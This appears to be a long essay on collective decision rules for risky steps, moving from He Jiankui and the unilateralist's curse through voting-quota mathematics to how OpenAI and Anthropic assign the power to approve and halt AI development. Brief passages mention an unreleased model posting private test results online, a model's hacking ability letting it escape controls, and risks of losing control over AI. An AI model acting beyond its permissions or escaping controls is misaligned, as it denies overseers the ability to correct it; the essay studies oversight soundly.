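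He Jiankui deceived his overseers but didn't keep the project entirely secret. Ryan Ferrell, who handled his publicity, listed about 60 people outside the study who knew or suspected what he was doing. At least four of the scientists he told opposed or criticised the plan. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford paediatrician, spent up to 45 minutes explaining why it was wrong and assumed he had dissuaded He Jiankui, not realising that the trial was already under way. When Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate, was told of the pregnancy, he replied that the experiment put the child's health at risk and asked not to be kept informed. Their opposition had no effect because He Jiankui, who had the most favourable view of the plan, didn't need anyone's agreement.

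The case fits the consent and irreversibility arguments well. The parents signed consent forms, but the girls and their descendants couldn't. The medical benefit was doubtful, since the clinic had an established way to remove HIV from the fathers' sperm, and one twin gained no protection because she did not have the edit in both copies of the gene. These families would have lost little by waiting, because they could have had ordinary fertility treatment.

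He Jiankui's case fits the unilateralist's curse less neatly, because the curse describes people who act for the common good and the court found that the three defendants acted for profit. Ferrell, however, thought that money interested He Jiankui only as a way to bring about change. When a bioethicist asked He Jiankui about the published ethical criteria, he replied that he felt he had complied with them all. He later wrote to William Hurlbut, another Stanford scholar who had tried to restrain him, that he had "pushed too quickly" without an open discussion. He may have been both ambitious and sincerely overconfident.

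It is also uncertain whether a firmer rule would have stopped him. Hurlbut's son Benjamin, a historian, blames a 2017 American expert report, which said that trials "might be permitted" under strict conditions and, in his view, didn't draw a clear enough line. Alta Charo, who helped write it, asked whether anyone could really believe that a moratorium would have changed his decision. If she is right, a principle of conformity can guide people willing to defer, but it needs to be enforced against those who aren't.

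### Were the mavericks usually right?

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but doubts that it matters everywhere. He imagines a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. Although her rivals might not pass it on, she almost certainly should, because the drug must still get through many stages designed to find dangers. Markets likewise benefit from entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people think worthless. Armstrong argues that the curse matters most for rare but extreme disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies, where society hasn't yet built such safeguards. He gives future AI as an example of all three.

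His argument usefully narrows the principle. A team that tries an unusual training method on a small, isolated model, which several reviewers will later examine, is in a similar position to the drug researcher. The principle still applies to a team that publishes weights, because no later stage can catch its mistake.

The essay *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good* lists people who did great good by acting against prevailing opinion or authority, including Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. It argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, from loyalty to friends to the threat of prison, so a general principle of conformity would be one more obstacle to progress. It recommends that anyone who wants to prevent an action should argue that it would do some specific harm.

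That is good advice for most of life, but neither Tubman nor Semmelweis exposed millions of people to an irreversible danger. If hand-washing had proved useless, doctors could have stopped. The essay also mentions Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. He acted on his own judgement, but by declining to set off a response that could have led to nuclear war. The demand for a specific harm is harder to meet with a new technology, because the people best placed to identify the harm are often those who want to go ahead.

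Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour their principle. Much of what people now regard as progress began with dissenters whom most of their contemporaries opposed. In a 2013 working-paper version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas admit that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, which they call embarrassing. The dissenters' successes may be more memorable than their failures. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas also suggest that humanity may have been lucky, in effect winning one long bet on science. In that case people should still adopt the principle, much as a gambler who has won should still stop betting.

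Alternatively, the curse may have offset an excessive respect for authority, and removing it while that respect persists could make things worse. Freitas-Groff (2017), in *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, similarly suggests that people may already conform by instinct about as much as they should, so those who also adopted a deliberate principle of conformity would conform too much.

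This objection has some force in universities, where excessive caution could suppress unusual ideas. It has much less force in a company hurrying to release a model, because the pressure to conform there mostly favours the release. The members of a project team may fully agree with one another and still be acting unilaterally towards everyone outside the team. Their instinct to conform does not protect the public, and it probably makes the team more confident.

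Whistleblowers are a harder case, since they also act alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most of the officials with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. If he had followed an imaginary vote among those officials, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have wanted the information. This is sensible, but it gives a would-be unilateralist some freedom to choose voters who agree with him. A less flexible test is whether the act lets more or fewer people take part in a decision. By this test, an employee who tells a regulator about a result that her team has hidden is restoring a check that the team removed.

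Disclosure can also be dangerous. In 1979 the American magazine The Progressive published an explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works because its staff believed that nuclear secrecy was worsening the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether that was a mistake. But such a publication can't be undone, and the reasons for informing an oversight body don't justify giving everyone a weapon design or a dangerous model's weights.

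### When one person can block a good step

The curse also applies to vetoes. Suppose a step is worth +1 and any one of five people can veto it. The chance that at least one of them underestimates its value enough to veto it is again 58%. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can block a resolution. *The Heckler’s Veto Is Also Subject to the Unilateralist’s Curse* applies this to censorship, arguing that a reviewer who can suppress an article alone is as much a unilateralist as an author who publishes one against everyone's advice. The essay also raises the suspicion that people sometimes invoke the curse to protect an interest group's power. A safety board that cites the curse against a project team should accept that it also applies to the board's own members.

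The two mistakes are equally likely in this example, but their consequences may differ. A team whose good proposal is rejected can improve its evidence and try again, whereas nobody can undo a release that has caused an irreversible catastrophe. If the reviewers judge the good proposal afresh each time, it has a 42% chance of passing on each attempt and an 81% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

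Letting one person veto a decision can also cause irreversible harm. If one cautious reviewer blocks a vaccine that could stop an epidemic, people will die during the delay. Blocking an AI system that would detect an imminent cyberattack on hospitals may also cause deaths. A veto is safe only if somebody has compared the harm of waiting with the harm of going ahead, and the number of people who should have to agree depends on that comparison.

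## How many people should have to agree?

A quota is the number of group members who must agree before a step goes ahead. Raising it blocks more harmful steps, but also more good ones. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) analysed this trade-off for organisations that choose among projects. In what they call a hierarchy, a proposal moves up through the levels and goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, it passes from one unit to another and goes ahead as soon as one approves it. A committee's members all judge the proposal at the same time, and its quota can be anything from one member to all of them.

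Suppose a committee has five members who judge independently, and each approves 84% of good steps and 16% of harmful ones. (These chances produced the earlier figures of 58% for five people acting alone and 3% for a majority vote.)

| Members who must agree | Good steps refused | Harmful steps approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.01% | 58% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.3% | 18% |
| 3 of 5 | 3% | 3% |
| 4 of 5 | 18% | 0.3% |
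| 5 of 5 | 58% | 0.01% |

Sah and Stiglitz prove that the best quota is higher when the proposals are worse. A simple majority is best if members are equally likely to make either mistake and an unexamined proposal would break even on average. They also show that a larger committee needs a larger quota. Without one, adding reviewers can make the committee approve more harmful steps. If this committee grew to seven members but still needed only three approvals, it would approve 9% of harmful steps instead of 3%.

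### Weighing the votes

Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997), in *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations*, derived the best rule for a committee that chooses between two options. It should approve a step when

prior odds × likelihood ratio of the votes > loss ÷ gain.

The prior odds are the chance that the step is good divided by the chance that it is harmful, before anyone votes. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the votes would be if the step were good than if it were harmful. The loss is how much worse it is to approve a harmful step than to refuse it, and the gain is how much better it is to approve a good step than to refuse it.

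In the example, a member is 0.84/0.16 = 5.25 times as likely to approve a good step as a harmful one. Each approval therefore multiplies the odds that the step is good by 5.25, and each refusal divides them by 5.25. Three approvals and two refusals multiply the odds by 5.25, four approvals and one refusal by 5.25³, or about 145, and five approvals by 5.25⁵, or about 3,988.

Suppose the prior odds are even. If the loss is 100 times the gain, four of the five must agree, because a 4–1 vote raises the odds that the step is good to 145 to 1, while a 3–2 vote raises them to only 5.25 to 1. If the loss is 1,000 times the gain, all five must agree. At 10,000 times, even a unanimous vote is too weak, and the committee should refuse until it has more evidence. Passing an independent test that 90% of good steps pass, but only 10% of harmful ones, would multiply the odds after a unanimous vote by 9,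 to about 36,000 to 1, which would be enough.

The next table shows the average result under each quota, as a check on these answers. A good step gains 1, and refusing every step gives 0.

| Members who must agree | Loss of 100 | Loss of 1,000 | Loss of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | −1.10 | −15.4 | −158 |
| 4 of 5 | **+0.27** | −1.02 | −13.9 |
| 5 of 5 | +0.20 | **+0.16** | −0.32 |

The prior odds that a proposal is good matter as much as the stakes. If only one proposal in ten is good, those odds are 1 to 9, and four approvals raise them to only about 16 to 1. All five members would then have to agree even when the loss from a bad proposal is only 100 times the gain from a good one.

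Nobody can say exactly how much worse a catastrophe would be than a missed product launch, but the committee needs only a rough figure. At even odds, it should require unanimity if the ratio is anywhere between 145 and 3,988. The members' accuracy is a more serious problem. If each is right 70% of the time instead of 84%, five approvals multiply the odds by only 69, which is too little even if a catastrophe is just 100 times as bad as a missed launch. Overseers of rare disasters may not know how accurate they are, because they get so little feedback.

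Members also differ in ability. *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2002) gives a version of the proof in which each vote is weighted by the member's accuracy. Someone who is right 99% of the time should count nearly as much as three members who are right 84% of the time. Someone who approves everything should count for nothing, because she is just as likely to approve a harmful step as a harmless one. If one of the five members approves everything, a vote of four to one may amount to only three real approvals out of four votes. The odds then rise by a factor of 28 instead of 145.

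### Shared evidence and shared interests

Multiplying the members' probabilities together assumes that their mistakes are independent, as do the earlier figures for a majority vote. Dietrich and List, in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, argue that this assumption is often false for expert panels and probably false for every courtroom. Jurors all rely on the same evidence rather than observing the crime.

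For example, suppose the five members read the same safety report, which looks reassuring for every good step and for 5% of harmful ones. Each member approves 84% of the time after a reassuring report and 16% of the time after a worrying one. Five approvals then multiply the odds that the step is good by only about 20, instead of 3,988. Adding members can't raise the figure above 20, because they would all be reading the same report.

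Concealment makes this much worse. If the project team would turn a failed test into a clean report half the time, a unanimous vote based on that report can at most double the odds that the project passed. No quota can compensate for that, however honest and clever the members are. Giving one member the raw test results and having another commission a separate test would help more.

Shared interests weaken votes too. Suppose all five members hold shares that will rise if the company releases the model, so each approves 95% of good releases and 50% of harmful ones. Each approval then multiplies the odds of a good release by 1.9, and five multiply them by about 25. But a refusal from one of these members divides the odds by 10, because people seldom vote against their own interests without a reason. A board full of shareholders should therefore take a dissenting vote especially seriously.

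### Voting against one's own judgement

Even members who want the same outcome may have a reason to vote against their own judgement. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer described this problem for unanimous juries in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. If they do, they have presumably seen signs of guilt, so a juror with doubts may decide she is probably mistaken and vote to convict as well. If every juror reasons this way, a unanimous verdict can hide several jurors' doubts.

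Suppose all five committee members must agree, even though a harmful step would lose only as much as a good one would gain. If the other four vote honestly and all approve, their votes multiply the odds that the step is good by about 760, so a member with doubts should approve too. But if everyone with doubts did so, approvals would carry no information, and she would do better to trust her own judgement. These two considerations balance when a member with doubts approves 54% of the time. The committee then approves about 9% of harmful steps and refuses 32% of good ones. A simple majority vote by honest members would reduce both figures to 3%.

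This happens because unanimity is too strict for such low stakes. If the loss is 100 times the gain, a member with doubts approves only about 2% of the time, and if it is 1,000 times the gain, she has no reason to vote dishonestly. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich explain the general pattern, which David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks had found in 1996. When members are equally able, honest voting is rational only if the quota is the best one for the decision. When abilities differ but all votes count equally, the least competent members may sometimes do better by voting against their own opinion, even with the best quota. Strategic voting is therefore a weaker argument against unanimity for catastrophic risks than for ordinary ones.

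Experiments support the theory only partly. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) had groups of three or six people decide by majority or unanimity, sometimes after a discussion. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of a conviction when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. But the groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, contradicting the theory. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, which used larger juries, reports that people vote strategically less often than Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted.

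Feddersen and Pesendorfer's basic model also leaves out discussion. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds discussion between jurors and the possibility of a mistrial, and identifies conditions under which jurors vote honestly and unanimity beats every other rule. Feddersen was less optimistic, saying that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought" (quoted in Chen, *Judging the Jury Vote*, 2002). A safety board can at least have its members write down their opinions before hearing anyone else's, then discuss the differences before voting.

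### The costs of asking more people

The most obvious drawback of requiring more people to agree is delay. *On the Optimal Majority Rule* models large committees that consider one random proposal after another until enough members accept one. Requiring unanimity makes them wait too long, while a low quota makes them settle for a poor proposal. Members in this model disagree because the proposals benefit them differently, so the model fits a parliament better than a safety board. But one self-interested member can also hold up a safety board that requires unanimity.

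It also matters whether people review a step one after another or at the same time. In a five-level hierarchy with the same chances as before, a harmful step gets only 1.2 reviews on average before somebody rejects it, whereas a five-person committee always does five. But a step that passes every level needs five reviews in a row, so if each takes a week, approval takes five weeks instead of the committee's one. Sah and Stiglitz therefore expect hierarchies to save on reviews and committees to save time. Where teams might avoid review because of the delay, a company should probably use a committee and accept the extra reviews.

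A high quota can also leave no member feeling responsible for the decision. If four of five members must agree, one member's vote changes the outcome for a harmful step only when exactly three of the others approve it, which happens 1.4% of the time. She may reasonably wonder whether it is worth reading four hundred pages. If all five leave the reading to the others, the minutes will show a unanimous vote that contains almost no information about whether the step is safe.

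Finally, a group that needs too many approvals may be unable to act when inaction is dangerous. In *Are World Leaders Loss Averse?*, Gould and Rablen (2018) argue that heads of government who dislike losses more than they value equal gains will design voting rules for international organisations that give too much power to block decisions and too little power to make them. Anyone who designs a safety board could make the same mistake, particularly just after an accident.

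The rule accounts for the danger of inaction if the committee measures the gain correctly. Suppose releasing an AI system normally gains 1 unit and risks a loss of 100, so four of the five members must agree. During a cyberattack on hospitals, a working system would also prevent 50 units of harm. The gain is then 51, the ratio of loss to gain falls to about 2, and three approvals are enough. However, a project team that wants a lower quota has a reason to announce an emergency.

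### Different rules for starting and stopping

Organisations can require several people to agree before a step starts but let any one of them stop it. On Toyota's assembly lines, for example, any worker who notices a defect can pull a cord, and the line stops if nobody fixes the problem in time. This makes sense when stopping does little harm and can be undone, but continuing might do lasting harm.

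Suppose 1 in 100 training runs is harmful, a harmful run does 100 units of harm if it continues, and a two-day pause does 1 unit. An engineer sees warning signs in 84% of harmful runs and 16% of harmless ones. If she sees them, the chance that the run is harmful rises to about 5%. Continuing would do about 5 units of harm on average, compared with 1 for pausing, so she should pause the run even though it is probably harmless.

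With five such engineers, however, 58% of harmless runs would be paused by at least one of them. If all five were watching and could vote at once, it would be better to let a majority decide when to stop too. So the argument for letting one person stop a run depends on the need for speed and the likelihood that only one person has seen the problem. It supports a short pause that the group must then review, not a permanent veto. Restarting the run should need as many approvals as starting it, because the engineer's authority to stop it would have very little effect if the project manager could restart it alone.

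"Stop" is also ambiguous, since it could mean turning off a safety monitor or shutting down a system that a hospital depends on. One person acting alone should be allowed to take the option that is easiest to reverse, whether or not it is called stopping.

Time limits can reduce delay, but the rules have to specify what happens when the time runs out. Under American merger law, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days. They may then go ahead unless officials have asked for more information or gone to court. Treating silence as consent is risky for a step that could cause a catastrophe, because a team could win approval by overwhelming the reviewers with paperwork. But if silence counts as refusal, reviewers can block a step without giving a reason. A better default is to keep the step on hold and refer the decision to a more senior body, which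 must ask the reviewers to explain the delay.

Some emergencies leave no time for a vote. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the American president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. He must withdraw them after 60 days, or 90 in some cases, unless Congress authorises the operation. Presidents of both parties have disputed whether the law binds them, and Congress may find it hard to vote against a war that has already begun. Any emergency power lets people lawfully act before telling their overseers, who may then find it hard to oppose what has been done. Such a power should expire automatically and cover only steps that a later review can reverse, such as disconnecting a model from the internet. It should never cover publishing a model's weights, because that can't be undone.

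When responsibility is spread thinly, an organisation can name one person who must read the evidence, sign the decision and answer for it afterwards. Since 2016, British banks have had to tell regulators in writing what each senior manager is responsible for. A signature also shows later investigators whom to question, especially if the company keeps a register of such decisions. But that person's consent should be required in addition to the required number of votes. If it replaced the other votes, one person would again be deciding alone, and the company would approve 16% of harmful steps instead of 0.3%.

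## How do AI companies divide the power to approve and to stop?

In the committees described so far, every member has a vote. The largest AI companies mostly leave the decision to one or two executives. Reviewers advise them, and a board can intervene if it hears about the decision. METR found that companies' safety policies commonly include conditions for halting development. These conditions help only if somebody has the authority to act on them and is willing to use it.

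The table compares six companies, and at each one the project team proposes the step. OpenAI's row combines documents from 2025 and 2026. Anthropic's row describes version 2.2 of its safety policy, which the company has since replaced. The other four rows describe frameworks from 2025.

| Company | Who reviews | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision | What triggers a review | Known use of the power to stop |
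|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or his delegate | The board; its safety committee can halt a release | Each move from research to internal use to release | Pauses in training, delayed releases |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together | The board | Signs of dangerous capabilities; release | Training halted in 2026 |
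| Google DeepMind | Internal safety councils | The same councils or other governance bodies | Unclear | Signs of dangerous capabilities; release; some large-scale internal use | Not known |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Unclear | Release of a highly capable model | Not known |
| Meta | Internal and outside experts | Senior managers | Unclear | Signs of dangerous capabilities; release | A model delayed in 2026, by its chief executive's account |
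| xAI | Staff responsible for particular risks | Unclear | Unclear | Release | Not known |

### Grading the promises

The unclear entries are typical. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They often could not tell who had the final decision or a veto. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

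A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would score 54%. For governance alone it would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%, the widest gap of the four areas graded. This suggests that companies could improve their governance mostly by adopting rules that some competitor has already accepted. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, in which a company's own staff independently check whether it follows its rules. Anthropic scored 75% for having a senior executive dedicated to risk. Microsoft, G42 and Cohere scored 25% each, and the others scored zero.

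The scores are low partly because AI companies were compared with nuclear operators, which have had decades to develop their procedures. Stelling and colleagues also graded documents, mainly on whether they contained a promise at all. A company may follow strict practices that it never wrote down, or break a promise that earned it a high score. To learn more, one has to follow a decision through a particular company.

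### OpenAI's approval chain

Under the OpenAI Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a proposed release goes first to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from different parts of the company. The group reads one report on what the model can do and another on the planned safeguards. It can recommend the release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest better ones. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether to release the model and accept the remaining risk.

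Company leaders also appoint the group's members, for one year at a time, and its chair, who settles the group's position if necessary. Leaders can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster", so even a unanimous objection has no formal effect. A member who objects often may also worry about reappointment. The arrangement does make one person answerable for each decision, and it prevents the group from holding up an urgent repair. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, except where the information is highly sensitive, so executives would find it harder to hide a disagreement.

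The framework's strictest rule concerns models with "Critical" capabilities. In cybersecurity, for example, a Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI is supposed to halt further development if it has not yet specified adequate safeguards for such a model.

OpenAI had to apply this rule to Astra, a model it designated as Critical in cybersecurity in 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that the company did so without first updating the framework to specify the safeguards. OpenAI paused some of the work, introduced measures such as isolated test environments and extra monitoring, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Those measures may have been sufficient, but outsiders had no published standard to compare them with, and a company that writes the standard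 after building the model has a reason to choose one the model can meet. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had acknowledged on 18 August that the framework no longer fitted its systems and that it was rewriting it.

Another clause allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions are sensible, but a team that wants to release its model has an incentive to believe they are met.

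The quality of the advisory group's advice depends on the assessments it receives, and in August 2026 a dispute arose over who produces them. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report and then added OpenAI's denial, though the Financial Times did not withdraw its story. An OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and explained that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

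Both sides accept that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate risks, but they disagree about whether that still amounts to a team. Constantin was concerned that no single team now sees all the risks together, whereas OpenAI says Jain does. Seeing them together matters when risks combine, for example if a model's hacking ability lets it escape the controls on its biological knowledge.

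OpenAI wrote a second rulebook, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, to comply with SB 53 and the European code. It mainly covers models released to outsiders, and covers internal models only in some cases. OpenAI's lawyers oversee changes to it, and the board's safety committee sees the material ones. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI says in the document that the two together describe its practices and that the older one can go beyond what the law requires.

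A company that breaks the framework it publishes under SB 53 faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion when it restructured in 2025, so the maximum fine for one violation would be about 0.0002% of its value. In the earlier model of concealment, a penalty that small would hardly affect the decision to conceal.

### The agreement with California

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as a duty to shareholders. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the company through special shares that let the foundation appoint and remove directors. The foundation also received about 26% of the company, worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

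The memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) lists what OpenAI promised so that the state would not object. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. A contract gives the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require precautions, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

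The approval right could mean two things. If the committee must agree before a release, the release is a reserved decision. If the committee can only reverse the chief executive's decision, he can release a model first and inform the committee later. The Preparedness Framework describes the second arrangement, and the memorandum says the new contract should match existing practice. But OpenAI has not published the contract, as Not For Private Gain notes, so outsiders cannot tell which arrangement applies.

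It is also unclear how far the committee's power extends beyond releases. The committee oversees safety practices in both the development and deployment of models, but the strongest measure the memorandum names is halting a release. The memorandum does not explicitly let the committee stop a training run or withdraw a model from internal use, where most of the trouble of 2026 began.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend every meeting of the company's board. He receives the information the board regularly receives, plus anything else it is told about safety. However, this clause gives him no right to information the board lacks, so it doesn't help him if executives tell the board nothing, as allegedly happened with Microsoft's test in India.

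When the deal was announced, a critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter has since provided some evidence, testifying in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model and that its questions had delayed others. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, adds that he reported no pushback. These delays are the clearest known uses of the committee's authority, but because they met no resistance, they do not show whether it could stop a release that the chief executive was determined to make.

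In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Attorney General Rob Bonta, whose office had negotiated the memorandum, alleged that the company's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents. The lawsuit doesn't prove these claims, and we can learn little from the number of incidents about how serious they were or what the committee knew of them.

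### Two boards with nearly the same members

A nonprofit can hardly act as an independent check on a company if the same people run both. In early September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, Kolter was the only director of OpenAI's nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who had recently joined both boards, also ran companies that were prominent OpenAI customers.

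The memorandum reduces the conflict on paper, because even the company's directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety. It also requires directors who sit on both boards to attend annual training in their duties. But the mission-only rule doesn't apply until somebody classifies a decision as a safety matter, and a director who has just approved a sales forecast may be slow to see a launch date that way.

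OpenAI therefore agreed that within a year it would have a second director who served only the nonprofit. Shortly before the deadline it appointed Paul Christiano, who had helped develop training on human feedback at OpenAI and later worked on AI standards for the American government. He joined the nonprofit's board and its safety committee, but became only a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026).

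Christiano's appointment appears to meet Delaware's condition that at least two nonprofit directors, including Kolter, stay off the company's board, as reported in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California instead calls for a "current" nonprofit director to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read literally, "current" could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025. The appointment serves the clause's purpose under either reading.

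In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term, and that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He said that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and asked people to judge the company by behaviour they could verify from outside. An overseer who expects problems is less likely to assume that all is well when a team reports nothing, but Christiano is one member of a committee of part-time directors.

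Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although the nonprofit had hired people to give away money. The company must provide whatever help the nonprofit reasonably needs, and if they disagree about how much, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee could therefore probably get its own analysts if it insisted. Without them, it is much like the overloaded superior in Aghion and Tirole's model.

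### Safety reviews and safety cases

By November 2026 OpenAI required a model to pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to use by employees and then to release. This corrects a weakness of rules that apply only to releases, because employees may have used a model for months before anyone proposes to release it. However, the review results "may" go to the Safety Advisory Group but don't have to. A project team that chooses which results to send can decide how much scrutiny it gets. A list of results that must always go to the group would prevent this.

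OpenAI is also starting to use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should be able to make such an argument that a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to release.

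Stelling and colleagues distinguish three arguments a developer can make in such a case: that the model is unable to do serious harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm even if it could, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. The team whose model failed the biological weapons test can no longer make the first argument, and the third does not help much if the danger comes from a malicious user. So the team has to rely on its safeguards, and a reviewer knows to ask how often testers got past them.

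A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, whereas the night before the Challenger launch that burden fell on the Thiokol engineers who opposed launching.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" for its training runs. It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The doubt is fair, because engineers understand how a wing fails much better than how a new model might misbehave. But without that rigour, a document can be called a safety case without proving very much. The project team also normally writes the safety case, so the team can leave out a failed test as easily as in any other report. A safety case adds protection only if someone outside the team can examine the underlying results and refuse approval.

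### Anthropic's two signatures and its trust

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees its safety policy. Under version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, he and the chief executive together decided whether a model had reached a dangerous level of capability and whether the safeguards were adequate. They had to inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before releasing such a model. They also proposed changes to the policy, which the board approved after consulting the trust.

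Requiring two signatures is better than requiring one. If each executive independently approved 16% of harmful steps, as in the earlier examples, both would approve only about 2.6%. But their decisions are unlikely to be independent. In 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer, who works closely with the chief executive and has a similar stake in the company's success. He probably understands the models better than an outsider would, but would probably find it harder to refuse approval.

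The trust is meant to supply that outsider's view. Its trustees own no shares in Anthropic, but they hold a special class of stock that lets them elect some of the directors, and the goal is for them to eventually elect a majority. (Christiano was one of the first five trustees and left in 2024.) The trustees do not vote on releases. If they thought executives were taking reckless risks, they could replace directors, who could then replace the chief executive, but that would take much longer than releasing a model. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so the trust is weakest when investors are united against it.

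Version 3 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, relies more on published safety plans and regular risk reports. Semafor reported that Anthropic had also dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer commit to pausing unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for this change is that a careful company that pauses alone may let a careless one overtake it. That could be true, but the change makes the duty to stop weakest in a close race, when the temptation to take risks is greatest. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that if companies measure risk against one another, their standards may decline together.

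Later in 2026, Anthropic halted some of its training over security concerns anyway, NDTV reported. So a company can stop without having promised to, but without that promise its overseers have no rule to cite if it carries on.

### What happened when OpenAI's board used its power

The best-known test of a board's authority at an AI company began on 17 November 2023, when four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal power to do this without anyone else's consent.

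The board reversed Altman's dismissal within five days. Investors pressed for his return, and a planned sale of employees' shares, which valued the company at about $86 billion, was in doubt. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars but had no seat on the board, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Altman returned, and Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board.

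The directors controlled the company but not the people and computers that made it valuable. Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to resign believable, because they could have continued much the same work there, still using Microsoft's computers. The financial interests of the staff, the investors and Microsoft were aligned. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board had formal authority but lost real authority within a weekend.

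A board may still be able to stop a dangerous step. OpenAI's directors gave staff very little explanation for dismissing the chief executive, so employees had to choose between a popular leader and an accusation without details. The dispute was also not about a particular model, and according to OpenAI's summary of the law firm's investigation, the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety. Employees might have supported a board that delayed one release and showed them the failed test. Removing a chief executive threatens everyone's job and savings, but a delay of a few weeks usually doesn't. A board is therefore more likely to succeed with a narrow power to delay than with the power to dismiss, which it may be able to use only once.

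### Who ordered the pauses of 2026?

OpenAI stopped work on its most advanced models several times in 2026.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| July | Use of an unreleased model that had posted private test results online | OpenAI pulled the model back |
| After the Hugging Face break-in | Research tasks in which models could run code or reach the internet | Tasks resumed one by one after assessment |
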